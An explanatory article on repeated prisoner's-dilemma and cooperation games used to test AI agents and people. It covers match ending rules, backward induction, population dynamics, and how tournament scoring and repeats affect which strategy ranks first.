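# Short-run results and long-run outcomes in repeated cooperation games among AI agents

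## The repeated game, the population and the three time scales

In a repeated cooperation game, the same players play a simple game many times. Each player does better by taking advantage of the others, but all do better if everyone holds back. Biologists and social scientists have long used such games to study how cooperation arises, and researchers now use them to test AI agents. These tests usually give each agent a score, and many then let high-scoring agents gain copies or imitators, which changes the make-up of the population. Either way, researchers have to decide when to stop, and the agent leading at that point might have died out if the run had continued.

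Researchers are interested in AI agents because many assistants may come to act for different people at once. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, give the example of an online service that many assistants share. Each assistant can take as much as possible for its user or hold back, and the service slows down for everyone if too many don't hold back. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that only two of the hundreds of benchmarks on public leaderboards in April 2026 dealt with several agents at once.

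The agent in such a test can be a language model that chooses every move, as in *CoopEval*, or a program that a model wrote beforehand. Willis and colleagues use programs. A model describes a strategy in words, then turns the description into code that plays the game. People can inspect the strategy before anyone deploys it. Earlier work had also found that models choosing move by move can fail to notice even that an opponent is mirroring them. Writing a program also takes one query to the model instead of one per round, which makes long matches and large populations practical.

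### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known of these games is the prisoner's dilemma. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, tells the usual story, in which the police question two suspects separately and offer each a deal for testifying against the other. A suspect cooperates by staying silent and defects by testifying, and the payoffs are years off the sentence.

| Your move | The other cooperates | The other defects |
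|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting brings a player 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So a player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, but two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Language models mostly defect in single rounds. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models on one-round dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs, and the newer models almost always defected. Only the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

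### Repeated matches and five strategies

In a repeated match the same two players meet round after round and remember what happened, so a defection now can cost cooperation later. A strategy is a complete rule for what to do in each round, given the history so far. Five of them will recur:

- *Always cooperate* cooperates in every round, whatever the other player does.
- *Always defect* defects in every round.
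- *Tit for tat* cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move.
- *Grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects once, and from then on defects for the rest of the match.
- *Win-stay lose-shift* cooperates first, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3, and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0.

Here is what each strategy on the left collects over a match of ten rounds against each strategy along the top.

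| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit for tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 30 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 30 | 5 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A player that always defects never scores less than its opponent, but two such players end up with 10 points each, while two tit-for-tat players end up with 30 each. The four strategies other than always defect behave identically when no defector is present and no one defects by mistake, so a test run only under those conditions cannot show how they differ.

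These strategies respond differently to a single accidental defection. Two tit-for-tat players start taking turns defecting and average 2.5 a round from then on. Two grim triggers end up defecting against each other permanently. Two win-stay lose-shift players both defect in the round after the accident, and their low payoffs make both return to cooperation in the next round. But a win-stay lose-shift player that accidentally defects against always cooperate gets 5, treats that as a win, and keeps defecting.

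Such slips matter for AI agents too. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) used the payoffs above and had two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, devise strategies under aggressive, cooperative or neutral instructions. With a basic prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies averaged 2.99 a round against each other. When every move had a 10% chance of flipping, the average fell to 2.07.

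### Three clocks

In these games, "the long run" can mean at least three different things, because a test can involve three time scales.

Within a match, time is measured in rounds, and the long-run outcome is the average payoff per round once the match has lasted so long that the opening hardly affects it. Always defect scores 5 against tit for tat in the first round and 1 in every later round, which averages 1.4 over ten rounds and 1.004 over a thousand. Even on this time scale, the stopping point can change which strategy scores higher against tit for tat. After one round, always defect has 5 points and a second tit-for-tat player would have 3. After two rounds either would have 6, and after three always defect is behind, 7 to 9.

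In a population, time is measured in generations. In each generation, agents play and receive scores, and the successful types gain copies or imitators. The long run is the mix of types that this copying eventually produces. Even a few generations can contain a great many rounds. In the 2025 experiment, each of twelve agents played every other in a match of 1,000 rounds, so one generation took 66 matches and 66,000 rounds. Longer matches would have measured more exactly who does well against whom in the present population, but they would not have shown how copying would then change that population.

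New strategies arrive on their own time scale. Copying can only spread strategies already in the population, so new ones must enter by mutation, for instance when a user tries a different model or instruction. If new strategies never stop arriving, the population never settles permanently on one mix, and "the long run" has to mean the share of time it spends in each state (the stationary distribution).

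The three AI studies set these clocks very differently.

| Study | Rounds in a match | Generations | Arrival of new types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues (2025) | 1,000 | Until one type is left | None |
| Tewolde and colleagues | 5 on average, in the repeated games | 1,000 | None |
| Willis and colleagues (2026) | 20 | 2,000 | 0.25% chance per gene in each generation |

Some of these entries are more limited than they appear. In *CoopEval*, the models play only one set of matches, and a formula then uses those payoffs to calculate how the population shares would change over 1,000 generations. In the 2026 study by Willis and colleagues, each agent has two "genes", its model and its instruction to be selfish or collective. With 512 agents, that makes 1,024 genes and about two and a half mutations per generation. That is plenty, but the mutations only reshuffle three models and two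 instructions. The study's long-run results therefore cover only six types of agent and cannot show how these would fare against a seventh.

### Transient, absorbing, stable

Suppose a gambler and his opponent have twelve chips between them. They toss a fair coin repeatedly, and the loser of each toss hands over one chip, until the gambler has all twelve or none.

Holding none and holding twelve are absorbing states, which means that play never leaves them once it gets there. Every holding from one to eleven is transient, which means that play will eventually leave it for good. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* proves that a process of this kind must end in an absorbing state if it can reach one from every state. Whatever the gambler holds, there is at least a 1 in 32 chance that the game ends within the next six tosses. The chance that it is still going is therefore at most 31/32 after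 six tosses, at most 31/32 squared after twelve, and so on towards zero.

A game that is certain to end can still last a long time. From eight chips, it lasts 32 tosses on average. With 512 chips split evenly, the average is 65,536, and an observer checking after a few thousand tosses would probably see two players who both seemed set to carry on. A "transient" state is one that will eventually pass, however long that takes.

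Matches, like populations, can have absorbing states. In one game in the 2026 study by Willis and colleagues, agents harvest a shared stock that regrows. If all of them harvest intensively in one round while the stock is full, it drops to zero and stays there whatever they do in the remaining rounds.

"Absorbing" means something different from "equilibrium" and "stable", although both are often used in its place. Whether a state is absorbing depends only on where the process can go by its own moves. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is the only such equilibrium of the one-round prisoner's dilemma. An outcome is stable if small disturbances die out, for example if a few agents of another type enter the population and then disappear.

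In the 2025 experiment by Willis and colleagues, a run ended when all twelve agents had the same attitude. There was no mutation, so a lost attitude could not return, and every such end state was absorbing. The study calls these states equilibria, but some are not equilibria in Nash's sense. Among GPT-4o agents that had criticised and revised their own strategies, aggressive ones averaged 2.20 a round against each other, while a cooperative one averaged 2.53 against an aggressive one. In an all-aggressive population, an agent that switched alone would therefore gain, so the population is not a Nash equilibrium. It is not stable either, because a lone cooperative newcomer would outscore the rest. Yet 19% of the runs that began with equal numbers ended in this state, as did 49% of those that began with eight aggressive agents out of twelve. With GPT-4o's basic prompt, an agent in an all-aggressive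 population averaged 1.81 by staying aggressive and would have averaged 1.55 by switching, so that population was a Nash equilibrium. Distinguishing the two cases requires the payoffs, because the percentages only show how often runs ended in each state.

*Evolutionary games on graphs*, by Szabó and Fáth, reports that stability implies equilibrium under a wide range of rules for population change. However, an equilibrium need not be stable. If everyone plays tit for tat in the ten-round matches above, no agent can gain by switching to another of the five strategies, because none would earn more than 30. But a few agents who always cooperate would also earn 30, so nothing would drive them out.

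### The leader and the survivor

All this is needed to put one question properly: when does the leader at the moment of measurement differ from the type that lasts?

Short-run results and long-run outcomes can differ by chance alone. The gambler with eight of the twelve chips is ahead, but one time in three he loses everything. Results and outcomes can also differ when chance plays no part. Suppose a large population is split equally among always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat, and plays matches of ten rounds. The average scores are 20 for always cooperate, 24.7 for always defect and 23 for tit for tat, so always defect would win a tournament that ended here. If each type then grows in proportion to its score, always defect has the largest share, 41%, after four generations. By then, though, it has fewer unconditional cooperators to exploit, and tit for tat earns more. By the tenth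 generation the defectors are down to 21%, and they eventually die out.

Tewolde and colleagues found such a reversal with actual models. In a three-player game about paying into a common pot, where the players could also agree on payments to each other, the small model Qwen-30B had the second-best score when all six models were equally common. After 1,000 generations of the formula, it had the second-worst score and was one of three models that the others had crowded out. The ranking does not always change this much. In the repeated games, averaged over four dilemmas, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places both before and after, though they swapped order.

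## Deciding how each match ends

Anyone who runs a repeated game has to decide when each match ends and what to tell the players about it. One option is to announce the number of rounds, so both players know which round is the last. Another is to end the match at random, with the same continuation probability δ after every round. Many researchers instead tell the players that the match may continue, or tell them nothing, but have their program stop every match by a certain round. Even when the average match is equally long under all three rules, cooperation can be the best reply under one rule and a mistake under another.

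### Backward induction in a ten-round match

Suppose both players know that the match lasts ten rounds, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the previous section. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the standard argument that they will never cooperate. The argument works backwards from the last round.

In round 10, nothing the players do can affect a later round, so they face the one-round game and both defect. Because both will defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9, neither can gain later cooperation by cooperating in round 9, so both defect then too. The same reasoning applies to round 8, then to round 7, and so on back to the first.

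The argument assumes that both players know which round is last, care only about their own points and can choose any strategy. A player then needs no beliefs about the other to defect in round 10, because defecting scores more points whatever the other does. Defecting in round 9 makes sense only for a player who is confident that the other will reason correctly in round 10. In round 8, a player must also be confident that the other has this confidence, and by round 1 the argument requires nine levels of belief.

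If the chain of reasoning breaks, cooperating for a while can be the better choice. Against tit for tat or grim trigger, a player can score at most 32 points in ten rounds, by cooperating in the first nine and defecting in the tenth. A player who defects from the start scores only 14.

A player doesn't need to expect many such opponents, either. A player choosing between grim trigger and always defect would earn 30 or 14, respectively, against grim trigger, and 9 or 10 against always defect. Grim trigger therefore risks one point to gain 16, and it does better on average if more than one opponent in 17 also plays it. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that this break-even share predicts how people open a match. They ran a four-round version and an eight-round version, with payoffs chosen to make the share the same in both,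 and first-round cooperation was similar. If people cooperated in long matches merely because they couldn't reason backward through so many rounds, the eight-round version should have produced more first-round cooperation.

### How slowly people unravel

Perfect reasoners would reach the result of backward induction immediately, but people can approach it by trial and error. If most opponents cooperate until round 10 and then defect, the best reply is to defect from round 9, which earns 30 instead of 28. Once most players do that, defecting from round 8 is best. Economists call this gradual shift unravelling.

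Embrey and colleagues reanalysed five earlier experiments that seemed to disagree about whether experience makes people defect sooner. They also ran their own experiment, with 20 or 30 matches in about an hour and a half. In the version most favourable to cooperation, with eight rounds and a modest temptation to defect, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90% while last-round cooperation fell. Both changes happened because participants were giving up erratic play and learning to cooperate up to a chosen round and defect from then on. Among pairs that got past the first round, the most common point of first defection came about one round earlier for every ten matches played. Overall cooperation in this version first rose and then declined, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that people were learning to cooperate.

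*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) gives a better view of where this leads because its experiment ran much longer. The same people played online on 20 consecutive weekdays. Each day they played 20 ten-round matches with anonymous, randomly chosen partners, for payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1. Of the 113 people who started, 94 finished, playing up to 400 matches each.

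First defections came earlier and earlier for about a week. After day 7, Mao and colleagues could no longer detect a change from one day to the next. By then, 58 of the 94 players had moved towards defecting in one of the last few rounds. The other 36 kept cooperating for as long as their partner did, and earned less than the rest on every day after the first. Overall cooperation stayed above 84% throughout.

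A one-hour session would have misled an experimenter in two ways. At the experiment's pace, an hour holds about 34 matches, less than two days' play. On the first day, the two groups cooperated at similar rates and earned similar amounts, so the experimenter would have counted far too many people as lasting cooperators. One participant described starting out cooperative, being cheated repeatedly in the final rounds, and then defecting in round 10, later in round 9, and finally in round 8. The session would also have shown cooperation falling in the last two rounds. An experimenter who extended that trend would have predicted a collapse, but none occurred in the following weeks.

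It is harder to say whether the plateau would have lasted beyond the 20 days. Mao and colleagues simulated 100 agents that learn from their past opponents. With no resilient cooperators, the first defection moved back to round 1 within 400 matches. With 40% resilient cooperators, it settled at around round 9 and stayed there for at least 4,000 matches, and a share of roughly 10% was enough to stop a complete collapse. But Mao and colleagues assumed that these cooperators never change their behaviour, and the results depend heavily on that assumption. Embrey and colleagues instead estimated how each of their own participants learned and simulated 1,000 matches from those estimates. In the most favourable version, first-round cooperation was still above 80% at the end, but it was slowly falling, and removing the most cooperative participants made only a limited difference. The two experiments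 differed in payoffs and length, so both results could be right for their own games. In either case, an observer would see much the same behaviour after 400 matches, whether or not it was going to last.

### A random ending

When a match ends at random, no round is certain to be the last, so agents cannot use backward induction from a known final round. Cooperation can then be in an agent's interest, provided the match is likely enough to continue.

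Write T for the temptation payoff of 5, R for the reward of 3 for mutual cooperation, P for the 1 point from mutual defection and S for the 0 that an exploited cooperator gets. The match always reaches its first round, reaches the second with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. Two grim-trigger players therefore expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ)

points each. A player who defects against grim trigger gets T once. From then on the other player defects for good, so the best that remains is P in every later round, which makes T + δP/(1−δ) in all. Cooperating is at least as good if

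R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

Multiplying by 1−δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = (5−3)/(5−1) = 1/2.

Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change the result. Each time the match continues, its expected remaining length is the same as at the start, so if defecting in round 1 doesn't benefit an agent, defecting in round 20 won't either.

Tit for tat needs a higher δ than grim trigger because it forgives, while grim trigger never returns to cooperation. Against tit for tat, a player can defect, accept one round of being exploited, and then resume mutual cooperation. The defector gets 5 and then 0 over those two rounds, instead of 3 and 3 from steady cooperation. Cooperating is at least as good if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or in general if δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−S), which is 2/3 here. At a δ of 0.6, two tit-for-tat players expect 7.5 points each. Always defect would get 6.5 against tit for tat, but a player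 who alternates between defecting and cooperating would get 7.8. Testing tit for tat only against always defect would therefore wrongly suggest that it was safe.

The ending rule can also change which of two strategies scores higher. Suppose a single agent that always defects enters a large population of tit-for-tat players. It gets 5 in the first round of each match and 1 in every later round, while the tit-for-tat players, who almost always meet each other, get 3 in every round.

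| Chance of ending after each round | Average rounds | Lone defector's score | Tit-for-tat player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 14 | 30 |
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 5.33 | 4 |

The strategies are the same in every row. If high-scoring agents gain copies, the defector dies out in the first two rows and spreads in the third. At an ending chance of 50%, both score 6.

The scores in the first row, 14 and 30, are the same as in a fixed match of ten rounds, but the incentives differ. A player in the fixed match can score 32 by waiting until round 10 to defect, while a player in the random match can't plan this because they don't know which round will be the last.

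These are averages, and individual matches vary a lot. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, 10% of matches stop after the first round, when the defector is still ahead, and another 9% stop after the second, when the scores are level. A test with only a few matches per pair can therefore rank the agents wrongly by chance. One remedy is to draw the match lengths beforehand and use the same ones for all players, as Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand (2018) did in *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*.

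Their experiment shows that people respond to δ. With 168 participants and payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, the threshold for grim trigger was 1/4. Everyone played some matches with a δ of 7/8 and others with a δ of 1/8, and cooperation was clearly higher in the long matches. Among people who switched from short to long matches, cooperation jumped from 18% to 55% between one round and the next. Among those who switched the other way, cooperation started at 40% in the short matches and declined with experience. An experimenter who looked only at the first few short matches would have mistaken this leftover cooperation for a response to the new rule.

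It is less clear whether a random ending in itself produces more cooperation than a known ending when matches have the same average length. Arechar and colleagues list one experiment that found more cooperation, two that found no difference and one that found less.

### Random endings with a hidden cap

A cap on the number of rounds has little effect if matches rarely reach it. With a δ of 0.9 and a cap of 30 rounds, fewer than one match in twenty reaches round 30, and the average length drops only from 10 rounds to 9.6. With a δ of 0.99, the same cap reduces the average from 100 rounds to 26, and three matches in four reach the cap, so the game is close to a fixed match of 30 rounds even if the instructions describe a random ending.

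If the players knew about the cap, they could use backward induction from that round to round 1, even if few matches got that far. If they don't know, they choose based on how long they believe the match will last, but their scores still depend on its actual length. A strategy that happens to defect at the cap, in round 30, gains two points whenever a match reaches that round, so copying can spread it over many generations even if no player knows the cap exists.

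Hidden limits on match length are common in tests of language models. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), every match lasts 30 rounds, but the model is told only that there is a good chance of another round. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) also capped their randomly ending matches at 30 rounds.

Confusing the announced ending rule with the real one can change what a result means. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected the first version of their study of seven models. They had described a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a hidden random length and an upper limit that the players knew. When they checked, every match had run for exactly 15 rounds, and the models had seen the current round number but nothing about the length. In the valid responses, cooperation stayed between 89% and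 95% through round 15. In the first version, they had judged this cooperation against backward induction from a known last round. They withdrew that comparison because cooperating can be sensible for a player who doesn't know when the match will end.

### How language models respond to the ending

The most direct evidence comes from *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, using the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the neutral labels L and R for the two moves. They asked each model 50 times what it would choose in the first round, and 50 times what it would choose after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The answers describe a strategy with a memory of one round, which the researchers could then test against any opponent.

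In one set of trials, they added a sentence giving the chance that the interaction would end after each round: 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Llama played grim trigger at every value, apart from a few stray answers, and Claude always played Forgiver, which cooperates except in the round after the other player has exploited it. After GPT-5 had exploited the other player, it went back to cooperating in 43 of 50 trials when the ending chance was 1%, and in 42, 39 and 9 trials as the chance rose. Gemini opened with cooperation in 49 of 50 trials at 1%, and less often as the chance rose. Two tables in the supplement give different figures for an ending chance of 50%, 10 and 23 of 50 trials, so only the direction of the change is reliable.

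A model can respond to δ and still play a strategy that opponents can exploit. Llama's grim trigger was a Nash equilibrium at every value tested, including an ending chance of 50%, the threshold derived above. Claude's Forgiver was not an equilibrium at any of them, because it punishes for only one round at a time. An opponent that always defects alternates between 5 points and 1. When the ending chance is 1%, that adds up to about 301 points a match, against 300 for cooperating, so the weakness hardly matters. When the ending chance is 50%, defecting earns 7.33 points and cooperating earns 6. Pal and colleagues found that GPT-5's strategy was not an equilibrium at any of these values either, although it changed in the direction that theory predicts.

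A model's reaction to a stated ending chance can also differ from one version to another. In an earlier study by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 defected in every round once it was told any ending chance, however small. Pal and colleagues contrast this with their own results, in which GPT-4o kept opening with cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues tested values of δ from 0.7 to 0.9 in repeated games and found that cooperation barely depended on δ. With the payoffs used here, that range lies above both thresholds, so even an ideal player would have little reason to change.

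Pal and colleagues then had the models play actual matches, one for each of the 15 possible pairings, including each model with itself. When the instructions gave the length as "at least 10 rounds", every model cooperated in every round. When they gave it as exactly 10 rounds, four of the models still cooperated throughout, but GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all five of its matches.

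A separate trial helps explain the cooperation in round 10. In a single round with no further interaction, Claude and GPT-4o never cooperated in 50 attempts, and Gemini did so only 8 times. These three models usually defected in a one-round game, but not in the last round of a longer one. Llama cooperated all 50 times in the single round, so its cooperation in round 10 doesn't show how it responds to a game ending. GPT-5 ran with high reasoning effort, while the instructions asked every model for only a letter, without explanation. This may account for part of the difference between GPT-5 and the other models.

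GPT-5 wins a tournament among the five models because it defects in the last round. It gets 32 points from each of the others and 28 against itself, an average of 31.2, while each of the others averages 29.4. It would also spread if high scorers gained copies, since it outscores the steady cooperators whatever the mix. But once everyone played this way, everyone would get 28 instead of 30, and a newcomer that defected from round 9 would get 30 against them. GPT-5's strategy would then be the first step in an unravelling of cooperation from the last round backwards. None of the five models defected from round 9, so a population made up only of them would stop at last-round defection.

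Newer models differ even more. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models. Some of the tests were ten-round cooperation games whose instructions stated the number of rounds. In the last round, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 57% of the time, compared with the 10 to 20% that Affonso cites for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

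GPT-5 Nano behaves as backward induction prescribes, but so would a model that ignored the future. To tell the two apart, a tester could give the model the same game with a random ending and a high δ, where a player who looks ahead has a reason to cooperate with a partner who reciprocates. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared fixed and random endings in this way with smaller open models. The largest instruction-tuned model, with 32 billion parameters, cooperated more when the ending was random, while the smaller ones behaved the same under both rules. None of the models worked backwards from the last round. The largest seemed to associate random endings with more cooperation, without taking account of how many rounds were left.

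### The ending in Axelrod's simulations

Axelrod's work, the best-known evidence for cooperation in repeated games, has a problem with its ending rule. He invited people to submit programs for two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit for tat won both. He then simulated a population in which the 63 programs from the second tournament gained copies according to their scores, and tit for tat became the most numerous.

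Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, objected that Axelrod's simulated matches had a finite length. If every strategy had been available, constant defection would have been the only equilibrium outcome. But Axelrod's limited set of entries created many equilibria in which everyone cooperated and none in which everyone defected. In Nachbar's own simulations, which kept the equilibria of the finite game, defectors eventually wiped out cooperation. Before that, the population could seem for long periods to have settled into partial cooperation, which Nachbar calls "pseudo" convergence.

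In a review of Axelrod's later book, *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore accepts that Axelrod had simulated the finite game by mistake. But none of the 63 entries was written to exploit the ending, so the mistake did not necessarily affect the result. In support, Binmore cites a rerun by Linster, who used an infinitely repeated game instead and got results close to Axelrod's.

The reply holds for those 63 programs, but it doesn't cover a program that can count rounds. In a match of 200 rounds, the length used in Axelrod's first tournament, a player that follows tit for tat but defects in the last round scores 602 points against tit for tat, which scores 600 against itself. If types grow in proportion to their scores, a rare newcomer of this kind takes about 208 generations to double its share. In a ten-round match, where the scores are 32 and 30, it takes about eleven. Longer matches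 therefore make a cooperative population look stable for longer, even though the same kind of newcomer can still undermine it.

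## Turning match results into a ranking

Once the matches are over, a tester has a score for every pair of agents and usually wants one number for each agent. The common method is to put the scores in a table and average each row. With a δ of 0.9, always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat can expect these points per match:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit for tat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
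| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 24.7 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 23 |

As before, each entry weights every round's payoff by the chance that the match gets that far. A tester can apply these weights to matches of a fixed length instead of ending matches at random. Tewolde and colleagues did this with 15 rounds and a δ of 0.8, so that random variation in match length would not affect the scores. They warn against the plain average over rounds that some recent studies use. At a δ of 0.8, always defect earns about 1.8 points a round against tit for tat with the weights, but only 1.27 in a plain average over 15 rounds, because the plain average gives too little weight to the profitable first round.

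### What the average assumes

Always defect wins this tournament. But a row average weights every column equally, so it predicts an agent's score only while the agent meets all three types equally often.

Let c, d and t be the shares of always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat. Compared with tit for tat, always defect earns 20 more points against always cooperate, 1 more against always defect and 16 fewer against tit for tat, so tit for tat is ahead when 16t > 20c + d. With equal shares, always defect is ahead because 16t is 5.3 and 20c + d is 7. With 40% tit for tat and 30% of each other type, tit for tat averages 23.7 points per match and always defect averages 23.6.

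Longer matches would not change the winner. If matches last n rounds on average, always defect collects 7n + 4 points over its three matches and tit for tat collects 7n − 1, a total lead of 5 points at any length. Always defect wins here because a third of the field are cooperators that never retaliate. As the previous section showed, a lone defector among tit-for-tat players loses at a δ of 0.9.

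The list of entrants matters for the same reason. Adding a second copy of tit for tat changes the averages to 24.8 for tit for tat, 22.5 for always cooperate and 22 for always defect, which drops from first place to last. Adding grim trigger would have the same effect, since it behaves like tit for tat against these opponents. Adding a second copy of always cooperate would instead raise always defect's average to 31. Tests of AI agents often include near-copies, such as the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash in *CoopEval*.

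Testers also have to decide whether agents play against their own type. Without those matches, always defect averages 32 and tit for tat averages 19.5. Leaving them out hides the main weakness of always defect, which is its poor score against itself.

### Matches won and points scored

Many games and sports rank players by matches won. Always defect also comes first by that measure, with two wins to none for the others.

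Tit for tat can never outscore its partner in a match. It scores 5 only when the partner returns to cooperation after a run of defections, and the partner already scored 5 in the first round of that run. These 5s alternate, starting with the partner's, so tit for tat finishes either level or 5 points behind. It can still win a tournament on total points, because it earns a steady 3 a round with anyone willing to cooperate, and its partners may score highly in their other matches too rarely to match that.

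Counting wins also changes the game by making mutual cooperation worth no more than mutual defection, since a match that ends 30–30 and one that ends 10–10 are both draws. *Skill Issue* (2026), a study of whether language models' skills hold up across languages, uses a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which the player with the higher total wins. A model that always defects cannot lose that game, so a high win rate is poor evidence that the model could earn many points. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that language models' wins and score differential both grew with the number of rounds. Neither measure shows whether the models were earning close to 3 points a round or barely more than 1.

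Winning matches and scoring points don't always conflict. In *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2016) found that extortionate strategies won many matches but ranked poorly on points, while a few others, including a trained strategy called Looker Up, did well on both.

A third criterion is the score against strong opponents. Always defect led because of its matches against always cooperate, which came last. If a tester drops all matches against always cooperate, tit for tat averages 19.5, always cooperate 15 and always defect 12.

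| How the tester reads the result | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average points, equal shares | 20 | 24.7 | 23 |
| The same, without matches against one's own type | 15 | 32 | 19.5 |
| Average points against the top two only | 15 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Average points with a second tit for tat entered | 22.5 | 22 | 24.8 |
| Average points with a temptation payoff of 4 | 20 | 21 | 23 |

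### Axelrod's first tournament, scored again

Axelrod's first tournament had 14 submitted programs and one that moved at random. Each played 200 rounds against every program, including a copy of itself, and tit for tat won with an average of 504 points per match. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalyzes the published scores under different rules for picking a winner.

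Tit for tat came last in the ranking by matches won, because it won none. The program with the most wins, twelve, came eleventh on points. Across all 15 programs, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.10. In a larger 2004 tournament, with 223 programs and occasional random errors, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points.

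Next, Rapoport and colleagues split the programs into three groups of five and sent each group's top scorer to a final. They tried all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit for tat reached the final most often, in 42% of cases, but won only 11% of the tournaments. The program that had originally come second won 30%, and the one that had come sixth won 25%.

The margins in these finals were tiny. The scores of the two more successful programs are consistent with cooperating with a cooperative partner for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. This earns 594 + 5 + 1 = 600 points against tit for tat, the same as cooperating to the end, but cuts tit for tat's score to 595. In a final with tit for tat and another steady cooperator, such a program wins by 1,796 points to 1,795. The format changed the winner, but only by one point and only because the entrants knew when the match would end.

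The field of entrants made a bigger difference. Axelrod had noticed that two lower-ranked programs, Downing and Graaskamp, largely decided the order among the top eight, and he called them kingmakers. Tit for tat earned 597 points against each of them, while the third-placed program earned 158 and 433. If the published scores are averaged without these two programs, the third-placed program comes first with about 515 points, and tit for tat comes eighth with about 490.

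Rapoport and colleagues also doubt that the ranking would hold under other payoffs. They did not rerun the tournament to check, and the original code is lost, but the three-strategy table supports their doubt. Lowering the temptation payoff from 5 to 4 puts tit for tat ahead of always defect, 23 to 21.

### Too few repeats

When agents' expected scores are close, chance can decide their order. Suppose a tester draws the length of every match separately, with a δ of 0.9, and plays three matches for each pairing in the three-strategy table. Always defect is expected to lead tit for tat by 1.7 points, but the standard deviation of that lead is about 12. Tit for tat will finish ahead in a little under half of such tests. With 100 matches per pairing, it will still finish ahead in about one test in five.

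Using the same set of match lengths for every pairing, the remedy from the previous section, solves this problem. The totals of 7n + 4 and 7n − 1 then apply to the same n, and the always-defect strategy leads by 1.7 every time. With language models, shared lengths remove only part of the noise, because a model can also make different moves in identical situations.

In Axelrod's second tournament, every pairing played five matches with the same set of lengths, but chance still affected the results because some of the 63 programs made random choices. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the repeats, a program by Otto Borufsen won about 31%, and seven others won at least once. Tit for tat averaged 2.878 points a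 round and Borufsen's program averaged 2.861. Tit for tat was the best program in that field, but Axelrod ran the tournament only once, and there was more than a one-in-three chance that another program would win.

The program that came second in the original fell to twelfth. Knight and colleagues found a bug in its code that let a counter carry over from one match to the next, and they used a corrected version. They could not tell whether the bug had affected the original result. Testers of AI agents face a similar risk if they don't clear an agent's memory between matches.

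Studies of language models often use few repeats because every move costs money. Tewolde and colleagues played each combination of models three times and rely on results pooled over many combinations, because results from a single combination may not be statistically significant. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) names the group with the highest total score as the winner and repeats each condition five times per model. Five repeats may be enough when the gap between scores is large, but when it is small, a tester could resample the matches many times and report how often each agent comes first, much as Knight and colleagues did with their reruns.

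### What 45,600 tournaments found

More repeats make a ranking more precise for one field and one set of rules, but other fields may still produce other winners. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, varied both the field and the rules. They made about 11,400 random draws, each of which set the strategies (3 to 195 from a library of 195), the match length (1 to 200 rounds), the chance that each move would flip, the chance that the match would end after each round, and the number of repeats (10 to 100). Each draw produced four tournaments: one with a fixed length, one with flipped moves, one with a random ending, and one with flipped moves and a random ending.

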